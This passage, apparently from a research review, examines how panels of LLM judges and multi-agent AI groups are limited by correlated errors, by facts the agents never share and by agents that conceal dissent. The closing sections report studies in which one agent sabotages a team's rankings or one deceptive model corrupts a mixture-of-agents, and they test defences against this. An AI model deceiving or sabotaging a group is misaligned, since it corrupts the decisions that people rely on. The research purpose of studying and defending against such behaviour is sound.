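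The effective number of votes doesn't predict how often the majority is right. By the same formula, the nine voters with shared failures in the earlier example have about 3.9 effective votes. Yet their majority was right 93.1% of the time, more often than the majority of five independent voters of the same accuracy (90.7%). An average correlation also doesn't capture joint failures, as Chen showed, so the loss of accuracy has to be measured separately.

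### The gap to an independent panel

Kohli simulated how the same judges would perform if they made their mistakes independently. The simulation divided the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them. Within each group, it picked each judge's answers at random, based on how often that judge gave each answer when the correct one was entailment, neutral or contradiction. If a judge answered "neutral" on 20% of the entailment items in a group, its simulated answer on any such item had a 20% chance of being neutral, whatever the other judges answered. The simulation repeated the vote on each item 10,000 times.

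The simulated panel was about 94% accurate on MNLI, while the real one scored 72.0%. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone would have made the panel more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro would have helped most, raising accuracy by 1.3 points.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Multiplying their nine error rates together gives an expected 0.04 such items.

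Kohli repeated the analysis on the other two datasets and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
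| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Gap to independent panel, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

The best judge clearly beat the panel on every dataset except MNLI. Rewording the MNLI prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness barely changed the effective number of votes. Having the judges reason in writing first lowered that number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

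### Ambiguous items and older models

Some of the MNLI gap comes from the choice of items. Nie and colleagues chose MNLI and SNLI items on which only three of the five original labellers had agreed. In one SNLI item, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the second sentence has the person falling to safety. The 100 people split evenly between entailment and neutral, so a judge can be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. Exact ties are rare, and reversing the labels on all of them changed the panel's accuracy by at most 0.7 points, but many other items have only a narrow majority.

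Nie and colleagues also had a new group of 100 people label 200 items from each dataset. The new majority matched the original one on only 86% of the MNLI items, below the 94% predicted for nine independent AI judges. The two figures come from different samples of items, but if 86% is a realistic target, the panel's shortfall on MNLI is about 14 points, not 22. The predicted figures look more realistic on SNLI and AlphaNLI, where the new majority matched the original on 94% and 97% of items, slightly above the simulated panels.

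The simulation can overshoot because it assumes a judge is equally likely to be right on all items in a group that share a correct label. Real items in a group can differ a lot, and some may mislead nearly every judge. Using ten groups instead of three raised the share of the MNLI gap explained by difficulty only from 6.8% to 13.5%. But the groups are based on how much people disagree, which is an imperfect guide to what AI judges find hard.

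Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the low number of effective votes. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, and the number was lowest on RewardBench, whose correct answers don't depend on a crowd's vote. Most of the 51 items that every judge got wrong were among the more ambiguous ones, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's wrong answer. But on about half of the 51, the panel wrongly answered "contradiction", which suggests a shared bias towards that label.

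Human panels are a fairer comparison than perfect independence. Kohli drew ten labels at random from each item's 100 human labels and estimated that such panels have 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. For nine labels, to match the nine AI judges, the formula gives about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9. These figures are well below nine because more people end up in the minority on ambiguous items. The AI panel had between 40% and 64% as many effective votes as the human one. Nine people who each labelled all 1,000 items might have fewer effective votes than this estimate, since their personal habits would affect every item.

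Several of the judges, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but newer models gave similar results. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash models, on the same three datasets. The panel had 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. Those figures imply average error correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, higher than in Kohli's panel, perhaps partly because the larger panel included up to five models from the same company.

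A vote among the five most accurate of the 32 judges scored 86.9% on SNLI and 93.8% on AlphaNLI, well above the older panel of nine. The five scored only 73.3% on MNLI, which again suggests that MNLI's uncertain labels limit how high any panel can score.

Li and colleagues also compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it, which avoids treating the majority label as the only right answer. The 32 judges came as close to the human shares as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Measuring how varied the judges' departures from the human shares were gave 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5. How many votes a panel is worth therefore depends on the measure, but all these figures are far below 32.

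Shared errors also affect judges that rate texts on a scale. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that current judges agreed more with one another than with human ratings on all seven sets of scale ratings they tested. On learners' essays, agreement averaged 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between a judge and the human ratings, where 1 is perfect. Some of this gap may come from unstated rating conventions, since most of the judges gave lower ratings than people did.

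### The average judge or the best one

An influential earlier study, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), found that panels work well. Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 voted on whether answers to factual questions were correct, a method the study called PoLL, for panel of LLM evaluators. The table shows agreement with human graders on three sets of questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

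| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Average of the three panel members | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost less than a seventh as much. It beat its average member on every set, but it beat its best member only narrowly on two and lost to it on the third. GPT-4 could have been a stronger baseline with a different prompt, since an instruction not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

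Kohli's MNLI results follow the same pattern. The nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel beat the average judge by 4.5 points and tied the best one. The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because Verga and colleagues compared their panel with GPT-4, while Kohli compared the panel with its own best member.

The more useful comparison depends on whether someone can identify the best judge. That requires items with known answers, and the best judge may differ between tasks. For example, Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench. A panel protects against choosing a poor judge. It can also dilute a judge's preference for its own answers. Verga and colleagues found that the panel's errors in scoring different models varied much less than a single judge's.

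Some panels beat their best member even when their errors are highly correlated. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check product descriptions. The 21 judges had an average error correlation of 0.36, or about 2.6 effective votes, yet their majority vote scored 95.0%, higher than any single judge. But when the panel agreed with the computer-generated label, as it did on 89% of items, the researchers usually counted that label as correct without human review, so a judge that rightly disagreed would have been marked wrong. A study of German law exams cited in *GPBam* (2026) is better evidence because it used experts' marks. Pooling three models raised agreement with those marks by up to 0.15 over the best model, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

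### Weighting correlated votes

Kohli tested whether giving some judges more weight than others could recover the lost accuracy, using three methods. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. The other two use correct answers from part of the data, one to weight judges by accuracy and the other to find the weights that minimise correlated errors.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
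|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights from accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights from correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel. Correlation weighting closed 21% of it on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

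Weights that ignore correlation can make a panel less accurate than its best judge. For example, four judges are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and always give the same answer, while a fifth, independent judge is right 80% of the time. For independent judges with accuracy $p$, the best weight is $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is 0.85 for each of the four and 1.39 for the fifth. The four have a combined weight of 3.39, so they outvote the fifth whenever they disagree with it, and the panel scores 70%. If the four identical votes were counted once, the fifth judge would outvote them and the panel would score 80%.

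Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, correct for this by adding a term for each pair of judges. If $J_j$ is 1 when judge $j$ votes yes and 0 when it votes no, the panel answers yes when

$$b_0 + \sum_j a_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk} J_j J_k \geq 0.$$

The $a_j$ are ordinary weights for single judges. If two judges often vote yes together when the right answer is no, their $b_{jk}$ can be negative, so their agreement counts for less than their two separate votes. The method estimates these numbers without being given the correct answers. With six judges, it scored 90% on judging whether a passage answers a question, compared with 82% for an ordinary weighted vote. It scored 79% compared with 72% on detecting toxic comments, and 68% compared with 61% on checking summaries.

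*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead models the hidden causes of correlation between judges' scores. Scores may rise together because an answer is good, or because it is long and the judges all score long answers higher. CARE separates these shared influences from direct links between particular judges. It then normally assumes that the strongest shared influence is quality and weights the judges accordingly. CARE could treat a bias as quality if it were the strongest shared influence, so the researchers suggest checking against a few human ratings when this seems likely.

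The CARE experiments used 11 to 20 small models as judges. The largest reduction in error was 26.8% compared with a majority vote, but only about 9% compared with a plain average of the same scores. One of CARE's two versions had the highest accuracy on five of six classification and preference datasets. The choice of version matters, because on a set of Reddit preferences one version scored 69.5% and the other 54.3%, while a majority vote scored 62.6%.

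Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as other weighted votes, but didn't test CARE. The gains from CARE and the pairwise method suggest that this conclusion is too strong, at least for other judges and tasks. But both studies' main results compare their methods with other ways of combining votes, so they don't show whether the improved panels beat the best single judge.

Choosing different judges can also help. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with judges that ranked 11th or lower. The best replacements improved accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points across four datasets, because the strongest judges' votes had been mostly redundant. They chose and tested the replacements on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

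## Agreement as a sign of correctness: repeated samples and different models

In February 2026 Perplexity launched Model Council, which sends a question to a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model at the same time and has a fourth model combine their answers. The trade publication CIOL wrote of the launch that "when models converge, users can move faster," and that disagreement is a prompt to dig deeper. Engelland describes the product similarly in *Why consensus is not verification*, saying that convergence indicates confidence and divergence is a reason for the user to slow down.

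Engelland, who writes for the Thomson Reuters Institute, warns that AI models share blind spots but ends the article by calling agreement between AI advisers a green light. The article gives no figures for how often the three models are right when they agree. Whether the advice is good depends on how often agreed answers are right, which researchers have measured both for repeated samples from one model and for panels of different models.

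### Fifty answers to each question

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding analysed samples that 53 people in a graduate computer science course had collected for an assignment. They asked three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (nano, mini and the full model) each question 50 times, collecting 265,000 samples in all. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple choice with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

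For each question, Ding measured self-consistency, the share of the 50 samples that gave the most common answer, and checked whether that answer was right. Higher agreement went with more right answers in all twelve sets of results, but only weakly. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. It was generally higher on AIME, probably because answers there can take a thousand values, so wrong answers are less likely to match.

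Other confidence measures did no better than agreement at predicting correctness. On 50 GPQA questions, agreement among GPT-4.1 mini's samples had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness. The correlation was 0.21 for the model's own confidence ratings and 0.19 for the probability it gave to its answer being true. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

The table gives the GPQA results. Three groups of students ran GPT-4.1 mini with a plain prompt, so its row shows ranges.

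| Model | Average agreement | Most common answer right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Share of those answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80–83% | 51–52% | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning in writing first | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The full GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model but no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. Ding suggests that post-training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but didn't test this.

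### Calibration and an auto-accept rule

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Self-consistency was badly calibrated on GPQA. Ding sorted the answers into groups by agreement and compared each group's agreement with its accuracy. The average gap was 41 points for GPT-4.1 and 22 for mini with written reasoning.

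Suppose a company automatically accepts any answer that at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples give, and has a person check the rest. Out of 1,000 questions like these, the rule accepts 770 answers, about 400 of them right and 370 wrong. About 80 of the other 230 are also right. The accepted answers are therefore right 52% of the time, compared with 48% for all 1,000. The rule accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, but the person still doesn't see most of the wrong answers.

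When GPT-4.1 mini reasons in writing, the same rule accepts only 590 answers, but about 425 of them (72%) are right, compared with about 38% of the rejected answers. Agreement therefore separates right answers from wrong ones much better for this model than for the other. The comparison is approximate because the two models answered slightly different selections of GPQA questions.

Recalibrating the score would not fix the rule for GPT-4.1. The company could accurately relabel "at least 80% agreement" as "52% likely to be right", but it still couldn't tell the 400 right answers from the 370 wrong ones.

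### Mistakes that repeated sampling preserves

More samples would not remove many of these mistakes. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who ran GPT-4.1 got a confident error, meaning that agreement was at least 80% but at most 30% of the samples were right. On some questions, all 50 samples gave the same wrong answer for every student who tried the question, even with different models and prompts.

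The order of the options is one possible cause, since every sample normally sees the same order. Ding had two of the models answer 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when the order changed, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. Mini's most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. The drops in accuracy are uncertain with so few questions. Still, if a model gives the same answer 50 times in one order and a different answer in another order, its self-consistency greatly overstates how certain the answer is.

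Ding also ran three Claude models on the same 48 questions, with ten samples each. Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent but a little more accurate, and 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. In both companies' model families, the most consistent model was not the one whose agreement best indicated a correct answer.

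Models from different companies also shared some mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as their preferences for particular letters would produce. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the 12 questions they both missed, which is too few to rule out chance. Repeated samples from each model showed high agreement on these errors. Model Council also draws on GPT and Claude models, so its users could take a shared mistake for two separate confirmations.

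Faulty answer keys may explain some of the confident errors. Ding says a minority of the GPQA questions look ambiguous or mislabelled. There could be more such questions than Ding suggests, because Opus 4.7 scored only 58%, while the best model in Chen's test scored 84.6% on a larger selection from GPQA-Diamond. The figure of 48% wrong may therefore be too high.

The study has other limits. The GPT-4.1 models are now old. The students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record which versions they used. Ding reran 48 questions with known versions and again found GPT-4.1 more consistent than mini (89% average agreement versus 82%), though the two were equally accurate. The main tests also left out models trained for long reasoning, which might be better calibrated.

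### Checking one model against others

A model that repeats the same wrong answer looks certain if we examine only its own samples. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare its answers with those of other models as well. Let $s_{\text{own}}$ be the average similarity in meaning among the model's own answers, and $s_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers. Then

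$$\underbrace{1 - s_{\text{cross}}}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{(1 - s_{\text{own}})}_{\text{inconsistency}} + \underbrace{(s_{\text{own}} - s_{\text{cross}})}_{\text{disagreement with others}}.$$

Suppose a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 with one another but only 0.40 with those of other models. Its inconsistency is only 0.05, which looks reassuring, but its disagreement with the others is 0.55, so the total uncertainty is 0.60. If the other models made the same mistake and $s_{\text{cross}}$ were 0.90, the total would be only 0.10, and the measure would barely detect the error.

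Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks, including answering questions, translating and summarising. They compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of the five, so both measures used ten answers. Total uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones better. Disagreement with other models helped most when a model was highly consistent. Even among the 5% of answers where the models were most consistent, disagreement was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Disagreement was most informative for tasks with a single correct answer.

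A second model can help detect errors without writing its own answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured how low a probability a second model assigned to the words of the first model's answer. This takes one quick pass over the text. On tests of general knowledge, trivia and grade-school mathematics, it predicted errors better than measures based only on the first model.

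Agreement among complete answers from different models can be a very reliable sign of correctness on some tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-235B each solved the same problems once.

| Test | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answer right |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85% | 99.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | about 48% | 70.2% |
| GPQA | about 13% | 76.9% |

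The GPQA figure comes from only about 26 unanimous answers, six of which the grader marked wrong. Liu inspected those six and found that two were correct but in an unexpected format, and a third gave the right energy per mole where the key gave it per gram. Misgrading might also explain why the panel's majority scored only 37% on GPQA, which is very low for these models. The MATH-500 result is more reliable, and it shows that agreement among four separately trained models can be strong evidence that a mathematical answer is correct.

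However, different models don't always give a better confidence signal than repeated samples. On 30 AIME problems, Liu compared panels of different models with equally large panels of repeated samples from each of those models. The mixed panels' most common answer was right 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more often. But the level of agreement among samples from a single model better distinguished right decisions from wrong ones. On GPQA and a second set of AIME problems, the mixed panels' gain in accuracy almost disappeared. It therefore seems safer to supplement a model's self-consistency with other models' answers, as Hamidieh and colleagues did, than to replace it.

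### Choosing an answer

A system that must return an answer can use agreement to choose one. The most common answer then only needs to be right more often than the alternatives. The evidence for this use is good. Liu generated 12 candidate solutions with Qwen3-235B for each of 674 olympiad problems and compared ways of picking one. The candidate Qwen rated highest was right 62.2% of the time, Qwen's most common answer 65.4%, and the candidate with the most support from the four-model panel 72.6%.

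Part of the panel's advantage may have come from including models that were better at these problems than Qwen. Liu acknowledges that when the members are very unequal in ability, the vote doesn't beat the strongest member, as Chen and Kohli also found.

### Deciding where to spend more computation

A system can also use agreement to decide when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stops once the answers show a consensus. The rule used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, or 60% fewer, with the same error rate. It also stops early when the samples agree on a wrong answer, but this does little harm, because 30 more samples from the same model would usually have returned the same wrong answer.

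Low agreement justifies more computation only if that computation can improve the answer. Ding sent questions with low agreement from smaller GPT-4.1 models to larger ones. This scored at most 36% on GPQA, while using GPT-4.1 mini for every question scored 40%, because the full model was no better than mini at these questions. Liu had more success by starting with two models and adding two more only when the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the 95.6% scored by all four models, with an average of 2.2 calls per problem instead of four.

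### Certifying that an answer is right

Accepting an answer without further checks requires much stronger evidence, which has to show that agreed answers are rarely wrong. Agreement alone can't show this. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, for their pairs of opposite claims, someone who knows none of the right answers can't rule out that everything two models agree on is false.

The actual error rate varied greatly between tasks. Gorbett and colleagues found that when two models accepted the same claim, it was false less than 3% of the time for simple statements, such as those about which of two numbers is larger. On three harder datasets, the typical error rate was between 8% and 37%, even after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes.

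A company that wants to rely on agreement therefore has to grade a sample of agreed answers from its own work. If it grades 368 and finds no mistakes, the upper end of the 95% interval for the error rate is just under 1%, using the same kind of interval that Chen used for the joint failure rate. Knowing the models' overall accuracy is not enough, because panels with equally accurate members can differ greatly in how often their unanimous answers are right.

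If too many agreed answers are wrong, the company can try to find the riskiest ones. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal activity to rank the claims that two models had both accepted. Among the tenth of claims it ranked as riskiest, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. The detector did much worse on kinds of data it had not seen in training. A probe trained only to tell true claims from false ones found the shared errors even better, so much of the benefit comes from a more accurate checker.

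### Good advisers often disagree

Users can also make the opposite mistake and lose confidence in a good panel because its members disagree. Three independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions will disagree on 27% of them. When they split two to one, the majority is still right 90% of the time, the same as a single adviser.

Larger panels disagree more, even as their majorities become more reliable. Sasahara and colleagues define a visible split as at least two votes on each side. For $K$ independent advisers who are each right with probability $p$ and wrong with probability $q = 1-p$, its probability is

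$$1 - q^{K-1}(Kp+q) - p^{K-1}(Kq+p).$$

The two subtracted terms are the chance that at most one adviser is right and the chance that at most one is wrong. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right on more than 99.999% of questions, but the panel visibly splits on 61% of them. If each adviser is less than 80% accurate, a large enough panel is more likely to split than to have a correct majority. At 70% accuracy, this first happens with 14 advisers.

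The size of the majority still matters. Suppose 14 such advisers vote eight to six. The probability that the eight are right is proportional to $p^8q^6$, and the probability that the six are right is proportional to $p^6q^8$, so the odds that the majority is right are $(p/q)^2$. At 70% accuracy, this gives the majority an 84.5% chance of being right, compared with 93.8% before anyone sees the vote. Only the margin of two counts, so an eight-to-six vote is as strong evidence as two advisers agreeing. It is therefore reasonable to be somewhat less confident after a close vote.

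A panel that rarely splits may deserve more suspicion. In a simulation by Sasahara and colleagues, 14 independent advisers, each 70% accurate, split on 95% of questions and were all wrong on about one in 20 million. When the advisers' hidden scores had a correlation of 0.5, they split on only 63% of questions and were all wrong on about one in 66.

Experiments that Sasahara and colleagues cite found that a single dissenting AI made people less likely to go along with the other AIs, whereas wider disagreement confused people. The researchers suggest that a system should tell users how much disagreement to expect from a good panel of AIs. If it merges the answers into one, it should still show a minority's warning of a serious risk, such as a dangerous drug interaction.

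## What a group does with private facts and with a deceptive member

In the panels described so far, members usually worked from the same question and facts. Members who know different things can offer one another more, but the group benefits only if they share those facts and use them in the decision. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when the decisive facts were spread among four AI agents, groups running most models usually failed to choose the right option, although a single agent with all the facts almost always chose it.

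### The hidden-profile design

The test is called a hidden profile, and psychologists have used it on human groups since 1985. All members receive shared facts that favour a wrong option. Each member also receives facts that nobody else has, and these private facts together point to the right option. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of the human studies, which found that groups discussed shared facts much more than private ones and were less likely to find the right option than groups whose members all had the full information.

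*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) gives an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails.

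One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out the bridge. A third agent knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck, which rules out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by its driveway. None of the four private facts settles much alone, so each agent has little reason to think its own is important.

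In Anthropic's version, four agents discussed and then voted on a choice between two options, in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying a property. Over 400 runs per model, the right option won a majority in about 85% of runs for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% for the other models. If the four agents had voted by tossing a coin, the right option would have won a majority about 31% of the time, so most of the models did about as well as chance or worse.

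Li and colleagues found a similar gap with 15 models from four companies. Across 65 tasks, groups with divided information were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups. Anthropic found that more capable models did better, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy alone reliably predicted how well its groups did.

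These agents talk to one another, whereas the proposers in a one-round mixture-of-agents never see one another's answers and so can't be swayed by a majority. But a proposer may still leave out a private fact, or the aggregator may drop it.

Krishnan (2026), in *LLM councils show groupthink*, measured how often the second kind of loss happens. On 16 open-ended writing and strategy prompts, a model that merged other models' answers kept only 22% of the good ideas that came from a single model. A version with peer review kept 24% of them, compared with about a third of the good ideas that several models shared. Picking one whole answer kept 37% of the single-model ideas. Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four*, treat this loss and the hidden profile as the same problem. The comparison is loose, because an editor may reasonably leave out a good idea, whereas a group that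 leaves out the dam chooses a flooded bridge.

### Facts that never come up

Li and colleagues tried several ways of helping groups of GPT-4.1 agents on three of the tasks.

| Condition | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.8% |
| Ordinary discussion | 23.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 10.0% |
| Agents know that their information may differ | 36.7% |
| Agents have instructions to share everything | 46.7% |
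| One of the four agents has instructions to dissent | 49.2% |
| Every agent must list all its facts first | 96.7% |
| Single agent with all the facts | 73.3% |

Once all the facts had been shared, the groups used them very well, so the main problem was getting the facts into the discussion. Summaries didn't help, presumably because they could only include what someone had already mentioned. A single dissenter helped a lot, but with two or three dissenters accuracy fell again. Larger groups also did worse, although they worked on different tasks from the smaller ones. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven.

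Agents may also disagree with the majority without saying so. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, compared what each agent told the group with what it answered in a private query. Their mathematical model uses three rates:

- $c$ is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority goes along with it in public.
- $a$ is how often an agent that goes along also changes its private answer.
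- $\gamma$ is how much more often visible dissent moves agents from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

When almost everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the correct minority by

$$1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma.$$

The minority grows only if this is above 1, which means that $c$ must be below

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, a correct minority can win as long as agents hide their disagreement less than 55% of the time. If $a$ rises to 0.9, the limit drops to 40%.

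On three of four benchmarks, groups gained less from discussion the further they were above their limit. Instructions to answer honestly made agents hide less. Models that reason before answering also hid less, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared evidence for their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion. These results may not hold for free discussion, because in the main experiment an agent could post only a recommendation and at most one private fact per round.

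### Averaging the expert's view

A group can also hear the right view and fail to adopt it. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, studied teams of four agents that talked for four rounds and then voted. In one task, the teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One agent, the expert, had NASA's reasoning about every item. The table gives the average ranking error, which is the total number of places the items are from their correct positions.

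| Task | Expert alone | Team of four experts | Team with one expert, not identified | Team with one expert, identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Survival at sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Choosing a student president | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert working alone, so discussion itself did no harm. Teams with only one expert did much worse, and telling them who the expert was barely helped on the two survival tasks. Pappu and colleagues conclude that these teams failed mainly because they didn't make good use of the expert, rather than because they couldn't identify one.

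Their transcripts show how this happened. In one moon discussion, a non-expert wanted to move a portable heating unit up the list. The expert objected that the crew would be on the light side of the moon, wearing spacesuits that control temperature. Another agent agreed with the expert's point but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three tasks, teams that compromised more did significantly worse, and teams that deferred to the expert did better. Teams' error relative to the expert also grew as they went from two to eight members.

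The agents in these tasks were small models from 2024, and agents can easily compromise on a ranking. Pappu and colleagues also tested stronger models on ordinary benchmarks, using 100 questions from each. For each question, they counted the member that did best as the expert.

| Benchmark | Team, expert not identified | Team, expert identified | Best single model | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
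| MMLU-Pro | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

The teams scored only 0.5 to 2 points below their best single model on four benchmarks, but 10.5 points below it on MATH-500. The paper's headline figures, which put the teams 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member, compare the first column with oracle accuracy, which no single member reached.

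These results also weaken the claim that identifying the expert isn't the problem. Naming the expert closed 41% to 80% of the gap to oracle accuracy on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro, where it made no difference. No real team would have this help, because knowing who is best on each question requires the answer key. There is therefore good evidence that teams fail to use an expert on the ranking tasks, but on the benchmarks much of the loss comes from not knowing whom to trust.

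When one member of a team tried to sabotage the two survival rankings, the result got only slightly worse. Pappu and colleagues suggest that averaging views to reach consensus dilutes a saboteur's view just as it dilutes an expert's. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because they tested saboteurs only in teams without an expert.

### One deceptive model in a mixture

Mixture-of-agents proved much less robust in the tests in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025). The system had three proposers and three second-layer models, whose drafts went to one aggregator. In each test below, one second-layer model was deceptive.

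On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3.1-70B had a length-controlled win rate of 38.1% alone and 49.2% as the mixture's aggregator. Making one member deceptive, Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model in the system, lowered the mixture's win rate to 37.9%, which eliminated the gain. Making a weaker model, Mixtral, deceptive lowered it by only 4.5 points. Larger aggregators didn't reduce the damage on this benchmark.

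The reading test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each draft came from a model that saw a different part of the passage, and the aggregator had to rely on these drafts because it never saw the passage. Mixtral, as aggregator, scored 37.9% without any drafts, 92.8% with honest ones, and 44.3% when one of the three drafts was deceptive. The honest models already had the right answer and argued for it, so the 92.8% doesn't show that a mixture can work out an answer from scattered facts.

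Removing the deceptive draft raised accuracy by 45 points, even though the group also lost that draft's part of the passage. One deceptive member lowered accuracy much less when every model except the aggregator had the whole passage, from 97.4% to 87.8% with Llama-3.1-70B as the aggregator. The two tests also differed in other ways, however, including which model was the aggregator.

Wolf and colleagues tried four defences, none of which requires knowing which model is deceptive.

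| Defence | Reading test | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 37.9% |
| Group the drafts by similarity and tell the aggregator the groups | 55% | – |
| Answer from every combination of drafts, then vote | 61% | – |
| Answer from every combination, then discard the smaller group of answers | 80% | 50.1% |
| Group the drafts by similarity and discard the smaller group | 82% | 50.2% |

The two best defences fully restored the AlpacaEval score and recovered about three quarters of the loss on the reading test. Voting may have done less well because the deceptive draft appears in four of the seven possible combinations of three drafts.

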